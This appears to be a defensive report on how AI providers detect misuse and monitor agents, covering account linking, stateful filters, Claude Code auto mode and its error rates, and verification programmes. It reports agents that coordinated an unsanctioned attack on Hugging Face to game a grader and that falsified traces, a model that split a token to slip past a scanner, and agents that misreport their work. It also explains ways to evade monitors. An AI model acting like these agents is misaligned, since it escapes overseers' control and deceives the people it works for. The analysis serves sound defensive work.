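- GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. A purpose-built tool searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked that they worked and rotated between them. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

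Stolen keys make misuse harder to detect because they spread one attacker's work over several customers' records and mix two users' requests in each record. Suppose a customer's software sends 10,000 requests a day and an attacker adds 100. Only about 1% of the requests would be the attacker's, so a summary of the account would describe the customer's business almost perfectly. If the provider noticed the attacker's requests and banned the account, it would punish the customer whose key was stolen.

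The provider therefore has to separate the attacker's requests from the rest of the account's traffic before it can connect them to anything else. It could look for requests that come from unfamiliar networks, carry different standing instructions or concern a different kind of work. A shop's customer-service bot that suddenly scans networks should be easy to notice. The same requests would stand out much less in traffic from a security firm or a reseller that passes on requests from thousands of people.

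### How investigators link accounts

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a full procedure for linking accounts, but their cases show that shared infrastructure can be strong evidence of a link. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one operator account. The operator had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites behind one deployment. OpenAI found accounts linked to two Chinese hacking groups that did different kinds of work but used the same networks.

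Timing is weaker evidence because many legitimate users keep the same hours. In an operation that OpenAI named VAGue Focus, the people using the accounts wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours, as are millions of ordinary office workers. Text is more specific evidence, and OpenAI matched what these accounts generated to the posts and biographies of particular accounts on X. Anthropic found influence operations that reused the same instruction files almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. Sharing these files meant that the people producing the content didn't need to know one another, but it also meant that investigators could search for the repeated instructions.

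A target shared by several accounts is harder to interpret, since honest bug bounty participants may all examine the same company. A user with an honest-looking record may also still be an attacker. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected genuine bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

An investigator who has found one malicious account could combine these kinds of evidence as follows:

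1. Collect details from the account, such as network addresses, server names and unusual passages of text.
2. Search other accounts for the same details.
3. Estimate how many unrelated accounts would share each detail by chance.
4. Put the matching accounts' traces in order of time and check whether the pieces form one operation.
5. Look for confirmation elsewhere, such as a published post or a tip from another company.

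The third step is the most important for avoiding false links. Suppose the attacker has nine other accounts that all use the same VPN as the first (a VPN is a service that hides a user's network address). If 5,000 other accounts use that VPN, including the attacker's nine, the probability that a random one of them belongs to the attacker is 0.18%. If a third of the innocent ones are active at the same hours as the attacker, also matching on hours raises the probability only to about 0.5%. But if only 12 other accounts contain the address of the attacker's server, including all nine of the attacker's, the probability is 75%. The other three might belong to victims or to researchers studying the malware.

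Linking also has to continue after a ban. OpenAI believes the operators of a Philippine influence campaign tried several times to return. An operation probably linked to Iran returned after a ban in 2024 and seemed to try harder to keep its different kinds of work separate.

### Summaries of summaries

People can't read millions of sessions, and the sessions of one busy user may be too long for a language model to read at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with this when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. In one example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. This could be a test of the website or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from one click, but might be able to from thousands of similar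 ones.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction separately. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words or images) to a few hundred, and records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used.
2. A language model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions.
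3. The model assigns the pattern to a level of harm, using definitions and examples that Anthropic has given it. Anthropic also tells it to flag harmful use that the definitions don't cover.
4. A person reads the reports with the most worrying ratings. If the report seems right, the person checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its definitions didn't explicitly include. Sumers and colleagues say that the reports on overall patterns were highly reliable too, but they don't publish the recall or false-positive rate, so readers can't compare this method with other monitors. Apart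 from activity by known testers, the worst misuse they had found was a small amount of advertising spam, so the system had probably not yet been tried against a determined attacker.

Incomplete summaries matter more when the evidence is spread out. If 98% of summaries are complete enough and the errors are independent, the probability that all seven summaries of a seven-part attack are complete enough is 0.98⁷, or about 87%. A report could still be right with one piece missing. But a summary can also cover its own conversation well enough and still omit the detail that would connect it to other accounts. For example, "The user fixed a failing web request" is a good summary of one ScopeCreep conversation, but an investigator would need the server's address to make that connection.

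Grouping by user is the larger obstacle to detecting such an attack. Because the ScopeCreep attacker had one conversation per account, each report would have drawn on the summary of only one conversation. Another Anthropic system, Clio, groups similar interactions from many users, but it could miss an attack whose pieces do not resemble each other. The provider would do better to link the accounts first and then summarise them as if they belonged to one user.

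### Stateful defences

A stateful defence judges each new request in the context of the user's earlier ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested two such defences on decomposition attacks. They wrote 50 dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models usually refused to answer. In the attack, a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, asked a strong model each part and worked out the answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but the attack got correct answers to 45.3%, or 50.6% with a weak model trained to split questions better.

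Filters that judged each request separately did poorly. Llama Guard 3 distinguished parts of dangerous questions from parts of similar questions that frontier models don't refuse with an AUC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

The simpler of the two defences reads a user's most recent requests together, up to about 100. It worked well when half of the requests were harmful. An attacker can defeat it by sending so many harmless requests between the harmful ones that the older harmful ones are no longer among the requests it reads.

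The second defence keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores each request separately.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads these 30 together, starting with the most suspicious, and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If the answer is yes, the system refuses all further requests from that user.

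With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for each user's collected requests. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the defence seems to need a fairly capable model to interpret the requests together.

Brown and colleagues found that diluting an attack heavily with harmless requests could greatly increase this defence's false-positive rate. To see roughly why, suppose an attacker sends 400 requests, eight of them harmful. At an AUC of 0.76, about 94 of the 392 harmless requests (24%) would on average rank above any given harmful one, but the system keeps only the top 30. Some of the eight would score high enough to stay, but others would probably drop out.

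The harmless requests in this test were unusually hard to tell from harmful ones because they came from the same field. If an attacker filled the gaps with requests for recipes, the filter would rank those much lower. The test is therefore most informative about how well monitors distinguish attackers from biologists, which is also where a false alarm would do the most damage. However, the simulated users were random samples of requests, whereas a real attacker's requests might fit together in a way that a good monitor would recognise. The monitoring models are also old, and newer ones would probably do better.

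The defence can't draw on a user's history if the user keeps changing accounts. Brown and colleagues point out that opening accounts takes time and money, and that frequent changes may look unusual. They suggest stricter checks of identity or payment. In the Anthropic cases, however, attackers had ways around such checks. GTG-50020 automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and separately tricked victims into completing a real identity check on the attacker's behalf. Neither scheme targeted accounts with an AI provider, but similar methods might work there.

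### Agents that coordinated without an attacker

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, although no user had told them to. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

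The agents were misbehaving rather than being misused, but combining many traces was still a problem. OpenAI gave the investigators the messages from the message board and about 1,300 traces that included the agents' reasoning. To check how complete the traces were, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the traces for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that well over 95% of the relevant messages had been written by agents whose traces it had.

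The messages showed that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and that the recipients often delegated parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The reasoning in the traces showed that many agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and wanted to trick the program they thought would grade them. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

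Some behaviour made sense only when the investigators read both the agents' traces and their messages. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise, such as shutting down the program they were supposed to break into. This would look like an error in a single trace, but the messages showed that other agents had recruited them to gather information for the group, often choosing agents with little budget left. A monitor that scored each trace separately could easily have classed these runs as unimportant failures.

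The board also helped explain traces that agents had partly falsified. About 7% of all traces showed a different command or result from the real one. All the cases METR found were small tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents had discussed the technique on the board and wrote openly about it in their reasoning, which they didn't try to falsify. METR couldn't rule out subtler changes, so relying on one kind of record is risky.

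METR used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, to combine and analyse records of less than a week of activity. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the incident. It sometimes missed data and adopted the point of view of the agents it was judging. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was deceptive. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text.

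OpenAI ran all the agents itself, so hidden identities were not a problem, but it still took a long time to connect the signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff who investigated linked the activity to ExploitGym and to a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, other staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing two days later. The attack on Hugging Face succeeded between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

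OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alarm didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Several people had already seen part of the problem, so a shared record of earlier alarms would have helped more than better detection of single events. Providers that investigate users can make the same mistake if separate teams handle malware and stolen keys.

### Privacy and wrongly linked users

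A provider has to keep a record of sessions to connect them. The longer it keeps the record, the slower an attacker has to work to avoid detection. If a provider deleted everything after 30 days, an attacker could wait a month between steps and look like a new user each time. But a long record also exposes honest users to curious employees, data thieves and legal demands. A stateful defence keeps the requests that look most suspicious, which for an honest user may be questions about poisons, illness or weapons.

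Summaries reduce how much text people read, but they can be as sensitive as the originals. A few lines about what a user wanted across a hundred conversations may reveal more than any single conversation. Sumers and colleagues say that Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries as to the original text, and that only its Safeguards team uses the system. They also say that having people read unflagged conversations would raise privacy concerns. This supports automatic triage, although the automatic system still reads everything.

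A provider could limit the harm to privacy by keeping technical details, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, longer than it keeps the conversations. These details would have been enough to connect some of the ScopeCreep accounts if the code contained the same address each time. They would be useless against an attacker whose questions are general and share no such details.

Linking accounts by mistake can harm people who have done nothing suspicious. Students at one university or employees behind one company network share an address, and customers of a reseller may unknowingly share a stolen key. GTG-50021, another group in Anthropic's report, took the account credentials of some people who thought they were buying cheap access to Claude from it. If a provider banned everyone connected to a stolen key, it would also ban the thief's victims. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's case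 reports give the number of accounts linked by mistake, so outsiders can't judge how common these mistakes are.

Providers can reduce the harm by treating a link as a reason to investigate and requiring evidence from the account itself before banning it. If a key was stolen, replacing it and warning the owner makes more sense than banning the account. Letting users appeal also helps the provider discover its mistakes.

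### What providers can share

An attacker who divides the work among several providers may not look dangerous to any of them, even though each sees part of the activity. Providers already exchange some information. OpenAI banned the accounts of a Chinese influence operation after a lead from Meta, and it got the company hosting the ScopeCreep malware to remove it. OpenAI also passes technical indicators to industry partners. Critics faulted Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 for having no public indicators, but its September 2026 report lists network addresses, domains and Telegram groups that attackers used.

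Indicators are fairly easy to share because they reveal little about honest users. But they can become misleading, for example when an attacker gives up a rented address and somebody else takes it over. Other providers also have to trust that the first one identified the attacker correctly. If it made a false link, providers that rely on the indicator will repeat the error.

Sharing conversations would reveal much more but would be much riskier. Besides the suspect's private messages, an attacker's traces can contain stolen passwords and the personal data of victims, who haven't agreed to have it shared. Privacy laws and contracts with business customers can also restrict sharing. It would probably be more reasonable for providers to ask each other whether they have seen a particular file or server, and to leave requests for whole conversations to the authorities.

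This would help with an operation like GTG-50020's, where the same attacker used stolen keys for several providers. It wouldn't help if each provider had received only ordinary questions. A company whose keys were stolen may be better placed than any provider to detect the misuse, because it can compare unexpected charges on all its AI accounts without seeing anyone else's data.

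## Monitoring in deployed systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run monitors on deployed agents. They give the most detail about task checks, which stop an agent from going beyond what an honest user wanted. They have published less about detecting users who lie, and much of that is about verifying users' identities.

### What the monitors read

Claude Code used to ask its user by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, in which a language model called the classifier makes these decisions instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier does not check low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project.

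Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might then allow it. It also removes tool outputs, which may contain prompt injections. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier got worse at catching overreaching actions when it also read the explanations and tool outputs. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

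*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar check in Google's browser agent. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one run, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never found the whole token. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of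 the model and built a monitor that reviews the entire run so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary.

The model had written, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it intended to get around the scanner, so a monitor that read those texts could easily have detected the attempt. OpenAI doesn't say whether its new monitor reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic's classifier would have had to recognise the trick from the commands alone, but it would also work on a model that didn't state its intentions. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary.

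### What happens after a flag

When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if no user is available. When Chrome's critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the model that plans the agent's steps. That model can return control to the user after repeated failures. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

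All three systems leave the final decision to the user. This makes sense when an agent has overreached or a web page has hijacked it, but a malicious user would tell the agent to continue. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action (overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model), and a malicious user isn't among them. It later added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server, but the user can still switch out of auto mode or run the command themselves.

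Auto mode addresses one weakness that GTG-1002 exploited. To a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction looks like a message from the user, so every job seems authorised. The classifier therefore also checks each job when the main agent hands it out, while it can still compare the job with the user's original request. This check wouldn't have helped much against GTG-1002 if the group's own framework handed out the jobs, because each one would have arrived as a user's request.

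Some other monitors target users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk requests to a less capable model. OpenAI planned to replace most of its account-level checks with checks on single requests, because not everyone would want to join its verification programme. A false alarm would then affect one request instead of a whole account. But if the new checks ignore earlier requests, users will be able to evade them more easily by splitting the work across several requests.

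| Monitor | What it reads | Agent's own explanations | After a flag | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | User's messages, tool calls and some facts about the code repository | No | Blocks the action; turns to the user after repeated blocks | Yes |
| OpenAI's monitor for long runs | The whole run so far | Not stated | Pauses the session and alerts the user | None |
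| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | None mentioned | Vetoes the action; the agent replans or returns control to the user | None |
| OpenAI's cyber classifiers | Requests to the model; details not published | Not stated | Send the request to a less capable model | None |

### How often the monitors are wrong

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material using step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested the stages on real tool calls by its employees, real cases in which Claude had overreached, and synthetic attempts to steal data.

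| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Vague declarations are a problem here too, even with an honest user and a full list of commands.

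A classifier with these error rates can still catch more dangerous commands than a human reviewer. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at one point a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but people also approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use.

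By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since users may just prefer a different approach. Still, people seem to think harder about a plan than about each command in a long series, so a plan may be a good place to ask for a human decision.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into recorded coding runs. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Part of the improvement came on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so it wasn't only due to tuning the classifier to known attacks. In another commissioned test, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because the average success rate was only 0.09%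 without it.

Evidence from real sessions also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But a language model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and none of them measured how often auto mode would stop a malicious user.

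OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no rates. It also reports seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. OpenAI published this statement on 20 July 2026, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from an evaluation and the statement is about internal use, so the two don't necessarily conflict. But that attack went unnoticed for about a week, so a few weeks without a known incident are weak evidence.

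### Which accounts are dangerous

Providers also learn from the accounts they have banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are a subset of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their methods. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

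Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds three components: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score.

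The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and had the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many, and several low-risk actors used more. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the way its framework let Claude chain the techniques together.

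The kind of technique an account used was more informative than the number of techniques. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others in the network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But they made up only 6.5% of the accounts, so a monitor that looked only for lateral movement would have missed the other 93.5%.

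These findings support monitors that consider how actions fit together instead of counting suspicious ones. However, Anthropic both chose the sample and designed the score, so some of the results may be built into the method. The score gives lateral movement and similar techniques the highest risk weights, so accounts using them would be expected to score higher. GTG-1002's confirmed break-ins would also have raised the impact component of its score, whatever methods it used.

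The sample also contains no honest users. Sixteen attack techniques may be normal for a security tester but very rare for an ordinary programmer, so the number of techniques could still help decide which accounts need an initial review, even if it doesn't help rank the attackers among them. The study's data can't test this, and it reports no recall or false-positive rate.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They say that Anthropic is developing signals for long autonomous attacks but don't report how well the signals work.

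### Agents that misreport their own work

An agent's final report is another declaration that a monitor can compare with the trace. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found 18 cases in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on new models. The other two came from companies that asked not to be named. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

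*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* distinguishes three ways in which coding agents misreport their work:

- The agent reports that something works although it couldn't check.
- It leaves errors out of its summary and claims success.
- It claims to have done work that, according to the trace, it never did.

In the first case the trace lacks the evidence the report implies, and in the second and third it contradicts the report. A monitor that reads the agent's messages and the tool outputs can therefore detect all three without guessing anyone's intent. Auto mode's classifier reads neither, so it can't detect misreporting. A provider that wants to catch both manipulation and misreporting may need two monitors that read different parts of the trace.

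In none of METR's 44 cases did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch them all. However, an agent that erased the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents. METR also selected the most interesting cases from its own tests, so the list can't show how often agents misreport their work.

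### Checking a stated purpose outside the trace

A trace may not show whether a client ordered a security test, so providers have begun to check facts about the user instead. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some safeguards for verified security professionals and has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration tests and the development of attack code, and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access covers authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

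The evidence Anthropic requires depends on the tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can use a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference. A company's own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

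OpenAI's programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks an individual's government ID, runs further identity checks of the kind banks use, and looks at signals such as the health of the user's device. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over the account.

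Verifying users can make the evidence in a trace much more useful, even with the same monitor, because it rules out many of the innocent explanations. In the earlier example, there were ten authorised tests for every attack, so actions common to both could not raise the probability of an attack above 1 in 11. If nine of the ten testers become verified and the attacker doesn't, the unverified sessions that look like security tests contain one attack for each authorised test, and the probability that such a session is an attack rises to 50%.

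Neither programme requires proof of permission for each target before a run begins. Anthropic relies on the testing team's confirmation, and OpenAI tells users to make sure they own the systems or have explicit authorisation. A verified tester could therefore attack an organisation that never agreed to a test. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have a record of genuine bug bounties, so some attackers might also pass verification.

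Both programmes include security requirements because a thief could also use a verified customer's account. Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to replace API keys at least every seven days and is phasing the keys out. Under this rule, the attacker who used a victim's key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless they could also steal the new key. Verified users remain under monitoring, since Anthropic usually keeps data from their sessions and by default requires that people can review automated flags.

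### What verification costs legitimate users

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand is making verification for Red Team Access take longer. Specialized Access has no target time. These waits are a serious problem for a firm that has to start a client's test next Monday. A firm that wants to use the relaxed safeguards for its clients also needs a separate approval for each service.

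Some people and organisations can be honest about their purpose and still not qualify for access. Individual bug bounty participants can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region or to anyone under 18, which excludes some students. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

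The checks can go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users because of its own technical error, then told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complains that OpenAI refused access even though the identity check had succeeded, and says that Anthropic's programme had given approval instantly. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but it suggests that two providers can reach different decisions about the same person.

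Both companies admit that approved users still get blocked sometimes. People who never planned an attack can be blocked too. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that a version control system runs automatically.

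At launch, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that security professionals might be affected while the company adjusted its classifiers. OpenAI expected to reroute only a very small portion of traffic, but that could still include a large share of security work. For example, if security work made up 1% of all requests and a provider rerouted 0.1% of all requests, up to a tenth of security work could be affected. Neither company has published figures that would show how many legitimate testers it blocks.

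### Base rates and staged review

Misuse may be even rarer at a large provider than in the earlier examples. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million sessions are malicious, and its monitor has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 10%, close to what the best monitors achieved on simulated decomposition attacks. The monitor would flag 94 malicious sessions and about a million harmless ones, or one real case in roughly 10,600 flags. At ten minutes per flag, human review would take about 167,000 hours.

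With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor would flag the same 94 malicious sessions and only about 10,000 harmless ones. About one flag in 107 would be a real case, and reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to check them all. Perfect recall would instead catch only six more malicious sessions and leave the million false alarms in place. At this base rate, reducing false alarms helps reviewers much more than catching the last few attacks, although missed attacks can still harm people.

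A provider can reduce false alarms by reviewing sessions in stages. A monitor that uses little compute checks every session, a more careful one checks only those the first has flagged, and people review what remains. As a rough guide, auto mode's second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the correct flags. If a second stage did equally well in this example, about 47,000 harmless sessions and 84 malicious ones would remain, or about one malicious session in every 560 flagged. Auto mode's figures are for single actions by overeager agents, so a system for detecting malicious users could do better or worse.

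Human review of the remaining sessions would still take nearly 7,900 hours. Another monitor that reads the same trace may not help much, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the earlier ones. The next stage should instead use information from outside the trace, such as the user's verification status or activity on linked accounts. Summaries of many sessions can also reduce how much people have to read.

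Staged review can't recover attacks that the first stage missed. In this example, six malicious sessions would remain among nine million unflagged ones, and a reviewer picking sessions at random would have to read about 1.5 million to expect to find one. To estimate recall, the provider has to plant attacks of its own, as Apollo did for Anthropic, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic those attacks are.

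The provider can also respond more strictly at each stage, starting with a switch to a less capable model after the first flag and ending with a ban after human review. This works less well for irreversible actions, because the damage may be done before a reviewer opens the case. The provider could hold each flagged action until someone has reviewed it, but with 47,000 false alarms, this would keep many honest users waiting.
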